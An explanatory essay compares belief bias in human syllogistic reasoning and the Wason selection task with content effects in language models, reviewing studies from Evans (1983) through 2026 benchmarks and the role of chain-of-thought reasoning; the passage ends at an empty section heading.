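# How context makes language models reason with bias or with consistency, and the parallel with people

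## Two kinds of thinking in people, and the claim that one network can show both

Dual-process theory holds that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic (System 1) and one slow and deliberate (System 2). Psychologists developed it largely to explain why people judge arguments sometimes by their logic and sometimes by whether they fit their own beliefs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, show a similar mixture. In 2022, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind proposed that a single neural network can produce both patterns without two systems built into it.

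Two arguments illustrate the human pattern. Suppose no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive. Does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes? Now suppose no millionaires are hard workers, and some rich people are hard workers. Does it follow that some millionaires are not rich?

Both arguments have the same form: no A are B, some C are B, therefore some A are not C. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, whatever the argument is about. This form is invalid because the premises allow every A to be a C. (They do imply the reverse, that some C are not A.) The counterexample is easy to see in the millionaire argument, because every millionaire is rich. It is harder to see in the cigarette argument, because people have to imagine a world in which only cigarettes are addictive, and they have little reason to try when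 the conclusion is already true.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments of this kind, told them to treat the information as true, and asked them to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. In the three experiments, pooled by Evans and Stanovich (2013) in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as the one about cigarettes, but only 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions, such as the one about millionaires. Logic also mattered, since they accepted 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

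An older defence of human logic held that people reason correctly from premises they have misread, for instance by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped.

Psychologists call this pull of the conclusion belief bias. It is one case of a content effect, in which reasoning is more accurate when a problem's subject matter supports the correct inference than when it conflicts with that inference or is arbitrary. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) report in *When fast logic meets slow belief* that almost nine decades of research on belief and reasoning have found the same result in formal and informal tasks.

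### From two types of thought to two systems

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed a dual-process account in 1975 while working on a different problem, Wason's selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. People tended to pick the cards that the rule mentioned and then give reasons that sounded logical. As Evans and colleagues summarise it, Wason and Evans concluded that the thinking people put into words was mostly of a different type from the thinking that had determined their choice. People's stated reasons may therefore not show how they made a choice, and the same caution applies to language models that write out their reasoning.

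By the turn of the century, Keith Stanovich and Richard West had labelled the two types of thought System 1 and System 2. *In two minds* (Evans, 2003) described System 1 as a collection of subsystems, shared with other animals, that run rapidly and in parallel and make only their final output conscious. Some are innate, but the ones psychologists most often describe come from associative learning, which Evans likened to what neural networks do. System 2 is slow and sequential and depends on working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about, but it lets them reason about situations that have never occurred. Evans gave the example of nuclear war, which nobody can learn to avoid from experience. His main evidence included belief bias and the selection task. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* then brought the two labels to the general public.

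Theorists disagree about how the systems interact. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold that System 1 supplies a default answer, which System 2 may then replace. On this view, people quickly answer "yes" to the cigarettes argument because its conclusion is true, and only those who look for a counterexample reach "no". Steven Sloman instead proposed that both kinds of processing run in parallel from the start.

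By 2013 Evans and Stanovich had narrowed the theory. They dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, which suggest two places in the brain, and went back to "Type 1" and "Type 2". They defined Type 1 processing as autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and makes little demand on working memory. Type 2 processing needs working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes about the real world. They treated the other paired attributes that earlier authors had listed, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, contextual and abstract, or biased and correct, as correlates that may or may not be present.

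They call it a fallacy that Type 1 processing is always wrong and Type 2 always right. For example, when the selection task describes a familiar situation, everyday knowledge points people to the correct cards, and cognitive ability makes little difference to whether they succeed. People still use the older labels, but usually only as names for the two kinds of processing.

Their best evidence comes from experiments that hamper deliberation. Under time pressure, or while holding something else in memory, people show more belief bias and less logical accuracy. If time pressure merely made the task harder, people would guess more, and both bias and accuracy would fall. Brain imaging also shows that different regions are active when people answer according to logic and when they answer according to belief. People of higher cognitive ability suppress belief bias only when the experimenter specifically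 asks them to reason logically, so an able person can reason either way about the same problem, depending on the instructions.

### One process, or two that overlap

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation both follow rules. In their view, belief bias is a conflict between two rules, from which other psychologists wrongly infer two kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich concede that conflict alone shows only that two influences bear on the answer, so they rely on the experiments with time pressure and memory load. But they also point out that any computable process follows rules in some sense, so the fact that intuition and deliberation both do so can't show how many mechanisms there are. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's article, objects that the model they end up defending looks much like the single-process model they reject.

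The mechanism behind belief bias is unsettled, even among people who accept that the bias exists. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes several possible explanations. People may accept believable conclusions without checking them and scrutinise only the unbelievable ones. They may instead reason first, then rely on belief when the premises permit a conclusion without requiring it. Or they may build a mental picture of the premises and search for a second, conflicting picture only when they dislike the conclusion the first one supports.

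The psychologist Wim De Neys argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that no good evidence settles whether thinking involves one process or two, and that the answer would be irrelevant to psychologists. Dewey replied that it does matter whether intuition and deliberation use one type of algorithm or two. This version of the question applies best to language models. A single network can in principle run two very different algorithms, so showing that a system is one network does not answer Dewey's question.

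De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenged a different assumption, which he calls exclusivity. It holds that System 1 cannot produce the logical answer to problems where intuition and logic conflict. In one such problem, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from either a small tray of 10 marbles, one of them red, or a large tray of 100 marbles, nine of them red. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it offers a 9% chance of winning and the small tray offers 10%. On the traditional account, only deliberation leads people to choose the small tray.

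Experiments in which people answer each problem twice are evidence against this. Participants first answer immediately, under a deadline, a memory load, or both, then answer again with no time limit. Those who end up correct on such problems were usually correct the first time. Those who end up wrong often take longer and feel less sure than they do on a matching problem where both considerations favor the same answer, such as one with eleven red marbles in the large tray. De Neys also cites a large study of classic bias tasks in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, a real but modest effect. He admits that no deadline can rule out deliberation.

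Exclusivity also creates a puzzle about when to start thinking. If System 2 must work out its answer before anyone can notice that System 1 disagrees with it, then deliberation has to be running already in order to decide whether it should begin. De Neys's way out is to let both answers arise as intuitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is then

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two strengths. When $U$ rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths, by suppressing one intuition or finding support for the other, and it stops when $U$ falls below the threshold again. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.4, and the stronger intuition probably goes out unexamined. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.9, and the person stops to think. De Neys offers the formula as a possible representation and does not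 fit it to data. What it supplies is a picture of arbitration between competing answers that needs no overseer who already knows the right one.

These fast correct answers may not come from a sense of logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* reports that an argument's validity influences people even when they only have to rate how likeable, bright or believable it is, which looks like an automatic sense of logic. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, doubt that it is. People regularly accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers, and they see the flaw only when "roses" is replaced with "humans". If people's quick intuition is that the conclusion follows in both cases, it is tracking something other than validity. They suggest it tracks surface cues, such as a match in wording between premises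 and conclusion, which happened to agree with logic in the materials of earlier studies. The effect on liking disappears when experimenters control for such cues. There is fairly good evidence that people often reach the correct answer quickly, but much weaker evidence that they do so by sensing its logic. Any correct answer from a language model might likewise reflect surface cues rather than logic.

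### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes by adding one likely token to the text and repeating the computation.

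The prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. It may contain only a question, or it may also include instructions or few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the question. The prompt does not change the weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. So if a model reasons with bias after one prompt and consistently after another, the same network has done both.

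After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good responses, so that it does what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for predicting the next, so it can use its own text as a scratchpad. Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

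### The single-system claim

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested earlier models from Google's laboratories (Chinchilla and several versions of PaLM 2) and from OpenAI (GPT-3.5). A later version of the paper also tested nearly a thousand people. The models did not write out any reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues ended each problem with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

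The three tasks, in order of increasing difficulty, were completing a simple comparison, judging arguments like those about cigarettes and millionaires, and the selection task. For both people and models, content had little effect on accuracy in the comparisons but a substantial effect in the two harder tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' main claim, based on these results, is that a single large transformer can mirror the dual behaviour of people, showing both biased and consistent reasoning "depending on the context and task difficulty". Reasoning is biased in this sense when answers shift systematically with a feature of the problem that should not matter. It is consistent when answers follow the problem's logical or mathematical form and do not change with irrelevant content or wording.

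The evidence about context comes mainly from the comparison task. A model reads "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and has to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true in reality, and "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise. A few solved examples took Chinchilla from strong bias to nearly perfect answers, and a simple instruction also reduced the bias considerably. But across all the tasks, few-shot examples helped only mildly, with larger gains on easier problems, and did not remove the content effects. Removing the instructions made little difference overall. So a prompt could shift these models from bias to consistency when the logic was easy, but much less so when it was hard.

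Lampinen and colleagues more tentatively suggest that the model has picked up from its training a mechanism that uses the context to arbitrate between competing answers, for example an intuitive one and a logical one. They call for evidence of this mechanism from inside the models.

They argue against the view, which they describe as common in machine learning, that neural networks are all System 1 and engineers must add a symbolic program to act as System 2. The view is appealing because "X is bigger than Y" implies "Y is smaller than X" for any X and Y. A program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules draws this inference correctly for puddles, seas and nonsense words because its rules don't depend on what the words mean. A network that has learned from text is not guaranteed to do so, and Evans himself had classed neural network learning as System 1.

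Lampinen and colleagues answer that people offer no guarantee either. Abstract reasoning may be a graded ability that content affects in both people and models. If better training and prompts can strengthen a model's control over its answers, fairly reliable performance may not require a second system. This is a strong reply to the charge that a network cannot reason as people do. It is less useful to an engineer who wants reasoning that content never affects, since matching people is a low standard on a task that most people fail. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that neuroscientists generally place the control of conflicting responses in frontal regions outside the language areas, so a full model of human reasoning might need a more explicit controller than a plain transformer has.

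### Three theses to keep apart

The claim that one model shows both patterns is about its behaviour. To test it, researchers can keep the network fixed, vary the content, instructions or difficulty, and check whether errors follow an irrelevant feature under some conditions and disappear under others. A score alone does not show bias or consistency, because low scores may reflect random errors and high scores may reflect surface cues or problems that appeared in the training text. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems to reduce the risk that the model had already seen them.

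The models' behaviour does not establish the stronger claim that something inside them arbitrates between the answers. A network could simply add up the support for each answer, with belief counting for the same amount every time. The support from logic would exceed the support from belief on easy problems but not on hard ones, so the network would appear to switch between them without containing a switch. Arbitration in the sense of Lampinen and colleagues requires context to change how much each answer counts, through some part of the computation that researchers can locate and preferably alter. They found that the models were less confident when a conclusion violated belief and, on the comparisons and the syllogisms, less confident about problems that people answered slowly. This is suggestive because it resembles the hesitation that De Neys reads as a sign of conflict in people, but a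 network that only adds up support would also be less confident in these cases.

The remaining thesis is that written deliberation plays the part of System 2 in language models, above all in reasoning models. A chain of thought resembles System 2 in that it is slow and sequential, and its text holds intermediate results somewhat as working memory does. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, it would also have to support decoupling, so that the supposition that puddles are bigger than seas stays separate from everything the model has learned about seas. Research on people gives little reason to expect that more deliberation always means less bias. De Neys notes that people can use deliberation to justify the answer they already had in mind, much as Wason and Evans's participants gave logical-sounding reasons for cards they had picked by some other kind of thinking.

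## Judging arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists test the separate effects of logic and belief by giving people valid and invalid arguments, half of each kind with a conclusion that people already believe. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) reports the acceptance rates for all four combinations in one set of arguments that Evans, Barston and Pollard gave to students in 1983. The students accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions, whether valid or invalid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones.

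In this set, validity affected students' judgments only when they doubted the conclusion. Evans and colleagues found stronger belief bias on invalid arguments in all three experiments, though the average was less extreme. The pattern fits the explanation that people check only the conclusions they doubt. Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said as they worked, and interpreted some of it as rationalisation.

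Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, proposed a score that reduces the four rates to one number. If $A$ is the accuracy on each kind of argument, the content effect is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}})\right]$$

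The first bracket is how much more accurate the answers are on valid arguments when the conclusion is believable than when it is unbelievable. The second is how much more accurate they are on invalid arguments, where the right answer is to reject, when the conclusion is unbelievable than when it is believable. A score of 1, or 100 points, means that the answers depend only on believability. For the students, the difference was 92 − 46 = 46 points on valid arguments and 92 − 8 = 84 points on invalid ones, which gives a mean of 65.

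Subtracting the average acceptance rate for unbelievable conclusions (27%) from the average rate for believable ones (92%) gives the same number. The score therefore measures how much belief affects the answers, not how accurate they are. Someone who calls every argument valid scores zero, and someone who flips a coin scores zero on average. The score has to be read alongside accuracy, which was about 60% for these students if each kind of argument counts equally.

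### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues varied the content of each problem while keeping its logical form fixed. For the simple comparisons, they had Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind, generate true statements such as "puddles are smaller than seas", and removed false or subjective ones by hand. Reversing a statement made it unbelievable. Replacing its nouns with invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps" produced a version that nobody has beliefs about.

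The syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) come in twelve groups of four, with one argument for each combination of validity and believability. All four arguments in a group use the same three terms, so an unusual word can't explain why one is judged differently from another. In one group, the valid, believable argument is "No flowers are animals and all reptiles are animals, so no flowers are reptiles." The valid, unbelievable one is "No flowers are animals and all reptiles are flowers, so no reptiles are animals."

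In the second argument, the premise "all reptiles are flowers" is false, so someone who rejects the argument may be objecting to that premise rather than to the conclusion. All experiments of this type have this problem, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Lampinen and colleagues told both people and models to assume that the premises were true, but this helps only if they follow the instruction.

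The participants were 985 people in the UK, recruited online in 2023. Each answered one problem of each type and then rated how much they agreed with statements taken from other problems. The ratings confirmed that people found the "believable" material much more believable than the rest. Three of the five models, Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2, were trained only to predict text. The other two, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, were instruction-tuned. All five received nearly the same instructions as the people.

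For each syllogism, the models assigned probabilities to two possible answers, "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid". If the more probable sentence counted as the answer, several models would get "valid" for every argument. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much the question raised the likelihood of each answer, compared with a prompt that contained the instructions but no question, and counted the answer that gained more. They did not apply this correction to the comparisons, because there the answer itself is a believable or unbelievable statement, and the correction would have subtracted the bias they were looking for.

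### Simple comparisons, with and without help

When Lampinen and colleagues showed both possible answers, people and all five models were so accurate on the comparisons that there was hardly any bias for a prompt to remove. The evidence that a prompt can remove it comes from the first version of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, published in July 2022. In that version, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla and a model a tenth of its size without giving instructions or showing the two possible answers. The models had to continue a sentence such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are".

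Under these conditions, Chinchilla beat chance only when the correct continuation was believable. Starting with "Carefully evaluate these logical arguments" or "Let's pretend that" strongly improved its accuracy on unbelievable continuations, although accuracy on believable ones remained higher. Solved examples helped more. One example built from nonsense words raised accuracy on every type of content. With five, Chinchilla's accuracy was close to the maximum and content no longer had a significant effect, but the smaller model remained biased.

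Nonsense examples are useful because they demonstrate the inference without giving any information about seas or puddles. But it is not obvious that they moved Chinchilla from relying on beliefs to reasoning. Before it saw any examples, Chinchilla also did poorly on the nonsense problems, and beliefs about made-up things can't explain that. Dasgupta and colleagues suspect that a tendency to repeat words from the prompt contributed, which would produce "puddles are smaller" in the sentence above. More generally, training a network to predict text does not particularly lead it to treat an unfinished sentence as a logic problem. The examples probably helped at least partly by showing Chinchilla which task to do.

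Some bias remained despite the high scores. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the likelihoods Chinchilla assigned to the correct and wrong conclusions without any premise. This difference in plausibility predicted whether the model would answer correctly. With five examples, the coefficient for the relationship fell from 2.06 to 1.26 but remained statistically detectable. Later experiments were consistent with this. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the instructions, Chinchilla's content effect on the comparisons became much stronger, even with both answers shown.

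### Syllogisms resist the same help

On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Lampinen and colleagues show the accuracies only in graphs, but their published regressions imply figures for three of the models. Chinchilla was right on 75% of the problems where belief and logic agreed and 44% of those where they conflicted. The figures were 85% and 27% for the medium-sized PaLM 2, and 92% and 50% for Flan-PaLM 2. Because the four kinds of argument were equally common, the content effect is the gap between each model's two figures, or roughly 31, 58 and 42 points. Guessing between two possible answers would give about 50%, so the medium-sized PaLM 2's accuracy of 27% means its answers were following believability and were not just confused.

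Flan-PaLM 2's 50% did not come from guessing either. Flan-PaLM 2, the large PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 accepted most valid arguments but also several invalid ones. Like the people in the study, they tended to accept believable conclusions regardless of logic, and their answers depended more on validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues had found the same interaction. Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 did not show it. They went by content whether or not the conclusion was believable, so they were more biased than people when it was unbelievable.

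Even among syllogisms with the same combination of validity and believability, models did better on the ones that people did better on. Larger models were generally more accurate but not necessarily less biased, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference.

Nonsense words are not a fully neutral baseline, so a model's accuracy on nonsense arguments can't be taken as its accuracy without the influence of belief. People and models both leaned slightly towards calling these arguments valid, and Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 leaned strongly that way regardless of the logic. Perhaps an argument is easier to accept when it gives no grounds for suspicion.

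The prompts that had worked on comparisons did little to reduce belief bias here. In the 2022 experiments, instructions changed how often Chinchilla answered "valid" overall but left the pattern of bias largely unchanged. Two or five solved examples strengthened the influence of logic, and the model began to answer "valid" more often for valid arguments than for invalid ones with every type of content. Substantial belief bias remained, however. It made little difference whether the examples used nonsense words or real ones, or whether their conclusions were believable.

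Asking Chinchilla to choose a conclusion instead of judging one helped far more. Given two premises and all the conclusions that could be formed from their terms, it picked a valid one 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability hardly mattered. (With the other scoring method, accuracy was only about 35% to 40%, but it still didn't depend on belief.) Dasgupta and colleagues point out that people, too, are less biased when they choose which of two arguments is valid than when they judge one by itself. Chinchilla seems to have had some logical ability that the yes-or-no question failed to bring out.

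### Where models are unsure and people are slow

A model's probabilities also show how close the decision was. Lampinen and colleagues defined confidence as the gap in log-probability between the model's best answer and its second best. Models were more confident when they were right.

The researchers then compared the model's confidence with how long people took on the same problem. To control for difficulty, they held the type of content constant and compared cases in which the model and the people were both right, or both wrong. Low confidence was clearly linked to slow answers on the comparison problems, but the link was fairly weak on the syllogisms, where it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

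The response times give limited support to the idea that slow answers and low confidence reflect the same inner conflict. On the syllogisms, people who took longer were not more accurate overall, and there was only weak evidence that extra time helped them when belief and logic disagreed. The networks did the same amount of computation per token regardless of how uncertain their predictions were.

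### Newer models make a different mistake

By 2025 the models had improved, and Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias in ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to know how the networks represent validity internally, but they tested behaviour first. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", covering all 64 combinations of premises. Each model judged the validity of the syllogisms twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought.

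For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the content effect works out as

$$\frac{(100 - 60.92) + (98.04 - 67.50)}{2} = 34.8 \text{ points}$$

With a chain of thought it fell to 9.6. The full accuracies, in per cent, are below, next to the students' figures from 1983.

| | Students | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
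| Valid, believable | 92 | 100 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 8 | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 92 | 98.0 | 100 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect (points) | 65 | 34.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 | 1.4 |

(The content effects for the models are the published ones. For chain of thought, the accuracies in the table would give 9.5 and 1.8.)

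The students and the models judged different arguments, so the sizes of their content effects are only roughly comparable. Evans and colleagues had picked forms whose flaws are hard to see, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues included every form. The content effect is the same kind of measure for people and models, but here it reflects nearly opposite errors. The students' main weakness was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B rarely did this, even when it answered directly. Nearly all of its bias came from rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as the argument that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. One possible reason is that a model that has learned not to endorse false statements may reject the argument for its false premise, "all canines are cats", before assessing its logic.

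Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested a wider range of 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured bias by subtracting accuracy where belief and logic conflicted from accuracy where the two agreed. Twelve of the models showed bias, and the average across all 14 was 10.8 points. The four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) each had a bias of less than two points. At the other end, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of 46.9 points. Two models, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Qwen3-Next, had negative scores, meaning they were more accurate when belief and logic conflicted.

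Most of these scores are hard to trust as measures of belief bias. Half of the 160 arguments use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues classed these as unbelievable. As a result, the arguments in which belief and logic "agree" are mostly invalid (64 of 82, going by the published totals), while those in which they "conflict" are mostly valid (58 of 78). A program with no beliefs would score a bias of 52 points if it answered "incorrect" to every argument, and minus 52 if it always answered "correct".

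A general leaning towards one answer probably explains the extreme results. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so it was close to answering "incorrect" every time. The two models with negative scores instead accepted too many arguments. Poddar and colleagues note that psychologists have criticised simple difference scores, because the same change in someone's readiness to say "valid" moves the percentages by different amounts depending on where they start. They argue that the criticism does not apply to models that give plain yes-or-no answers. But the students of 1983 also answered yes or no, and a general leaning towards one answer distorts the scores here much more directly. The result for the top four models holds up because they got over 97% right in both groups, so neither belief bias nor a general leaning could have distorted the figures much.

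Solved examples no longer helped. Adding four of them, including one designed as a belief trap, lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%. The drop is small, and whether it is significant depends on the statistical test. But it suggests that newer models can mostly tell what the task is from the question, without the examples Chinchilla needed in 2022.

### Is the bias gone, or hidden by thinking first?

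*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) is a Japanese benchmark of 5,000 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, the kind of argument that gave the Qwen models the most trouble. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of them, Qwen3-32B about 99%, GPT-4o 79.5% and GPT-4-turbo 59.5%. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, accepted only 7.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and honest, may have made some models unwilling to affirm factually false conclusions.

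The benchmark's weakness is that it contains only valid arguments, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. The ranking changed on some 300 problems from another Japanese collection, NeuBAROCO, in which belief and logic also conflicted. GPT-4o scored 94.0%, GPT-5-mini 91.9% and Claude 3 Opus 61.1%. A score near 99% on BIS therefore shows that a model can accept a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones.

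Nguyen and colleagues also retested GPT-4o on 100 of the problems it had got wrong. When they repeated the original wording, it answered only 5 correctly, so the errors were stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 87, and warning that belief and logic might conflict corrected 76. A more polite version of the original request corrected 65. Politeness has no bearing on validity, so if this result reflects reasoning at all, one irrelevant feature of the prompt offset another. The polite wording may instead have just made GPT-4o more likely to say yes, which on this benchmark would look the same as better logic.

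The most direct evidence that bias persists in a hidden form comes from testing the same model with and without the opportunity to think. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on BIS at medium reasoning effort and 69.2% at the minimum. BIS can't show how much of this drop is due to belief, since the model might have got worse at believable arguments too. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured both kinds of argument separately for Qwen3-14B. Answering directly, it accepted 97% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. With a chain of thought, it accepted 95% and 93%. Belief still strongly influenced the model's immediate answers, and writing out the reasoning overcame nearly all of that influence.

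Earlier models had shown a weaker version of this. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the journal version of their study, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report that chain of thought could sometimes make large models rely more on logic, particularly when the prompt contained examples of exactly the reasoning required. They also found that Gemini models newer than those in the main experiments showed similar content effects on syllogisms. Models now seem to reason in writing without needing to be shown how.

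However, Qwen3-32B scored 99.6% on BIS with its thinking mode off, slightly better than with it on. This may not mean that its immediate answers are free of the bias. Nguyen and colleagues did not forbid explanations, and some models gave long ones, so Qwen3-32B may have reasoned in its visible reply instead of before it. It may also have been inclined to say yes. The best models in the study by Poddar and colleagues may also have reasoned before answering. The prompt demanded a one-word reply, but Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS are reasoning models, which can think at length before they produce that word.

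In the models these studies tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the bias therefore seems to be hidden rather than gone. Showing that it had gone would require testing all four kinds of argument with thinking switched off and replies limited to one word. If a model thinks before every answer, a bias that never affects the answer does little harm on arguments this short. The bias matters more if someone turns reasoning down to save time or money.

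The parallel with people also starts to weaken here. People rely more on belief when they are hurried, as these models do when they answer directly. But the students in the 1983 study had been told that only logic counted, and they still accepted most of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. Qwen3-14B accepted fewer than 1% of such arguments after writing out its reasoning.

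## Testing a rule with four cards

In the selection task, which led Wason and Evans to propose two types of thinking, people test a rule instead of judging an argument. They see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People have to decide which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

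The correct answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The D could have a 5 on its back, and the 7 could have a D. The F can't break the rule, because the rule covers only cards with a D. The 3 can't break it either, because a D on its back would fit the rule, and the rule doesn't apply to any other letter.

Most people pick the D, but far more of them add the 3 than the 7. *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions* reports that of the first 128 students Wason tested, 46% chose the equivalent of D and 3, 33% chose only the D, and five answered correctly. One explanation is that people also read the rule in reverse, as if every 3 had to have a D behind it. Wason tried to prevent this with examples and explanations, but Lampinen and colleagues note that very few people then got the whole answer right. Even academic mathematicians score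 below 50% on rules like this one.

In another version, each card represents a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly choose beer and 16 than D and 7, although the two pairs play the same logical role.

However, the two versions are slightly different tasks. The letter task is to check whether the rule is true, while the drinking task is to catch people breaking a rule that applies whether or not they follow it.

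### Why the drinking rule is easier

Psychologists have proposed at least 16 theories of the task, collected in *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task*. Five ideas matter most for the comparison with language models.

Wason thought people looked for cards that would confirm the rule. Evans proposed instead that they pick the cards the rule names, which psychologists call matching bias. The two ideas predict different choices when the rule contains a "not". Under the rule "if D, then not 3", a D with a 3 behind it is a violation, so the correct cards are D and 3. Someone seeking confirmation would pick D and 7, while someone who matches would pick D and 3, which happens to be correct. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* that people still tend to pick the named cards. Matching explains the usual error well,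 but it doesn't explain why people choose the 16-year-old, whom the drinking rule does not name.

Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, argued that people have learned general knowledge about permissions: if an action has a precondition, anyone who doesn't meet it must not take the action. People who apply this knowledge know to check the 16. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, place such schemas between the rules of logic, which ignore content, and memories of particular cases. The theory predicts that people will also find an unfamiliar rule easy if they recognise it as a permission, and Cheng and Holyoak found this in people with no experience of the content.

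Leda Cosmides proposed a narrower theory, that people evolved to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. A rule should therefore be easy to test when it describes a social exchange. Her account also predicts that if the rule is reversed to "if you meet the requirement, you get the benefit", people will still check those who took the benefit and those who didn't meet the requirement, although logic calls for the other two cards. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) objected that she had misrepresented their theory as covering only permissions, when it also covered obligations and causal relations. A duty such as wearing gloves when blood is spilled offers no obvious benefit to take unfairly, so an advantage on such rules fits schemas better than cheat detection.

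Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, questioned whether the popular choice is a mistake at all. On their account people are weighing two hypotheses, that every D has a 3 or that letters and numbers are unrelated, and they turn the cards they expect to be most informative. The expected gain from a card is

$$G = H(\text{hypothesis}) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(\text{hypothesis} \mid x)$$

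where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $x$ is what the back might show. As an illustration, suppose that one card in ten has a D and two in ten have a 3, under either hypothesis. If the rule holds, half of the 3s have a D behind them, and if it doesn't, only a tenth do, so turning the 3 tells people something. Turning the 7 would settle the matter if it revealed a D, but that rarely happens. With the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, the gains are 0.61 bits for the D, 0.15 for the 3, 0.05 for the 7 and 0.01 for the F, which is the order in which people favour the cards. The model also predicts when they should change their minds. If four cards in ten have a D and eight in ten have a 3, the 7 is worth 0.24 bits and the 3 less than 0.01.

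This works only if people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger pack, but the question usually concerns just those four. Evans and David Over objected that the account was wrong as a standard of rationality and did not fit some of the data. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater modified the model to fit the data and rejected Laming's analysis in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996).

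### People and models on the same rules

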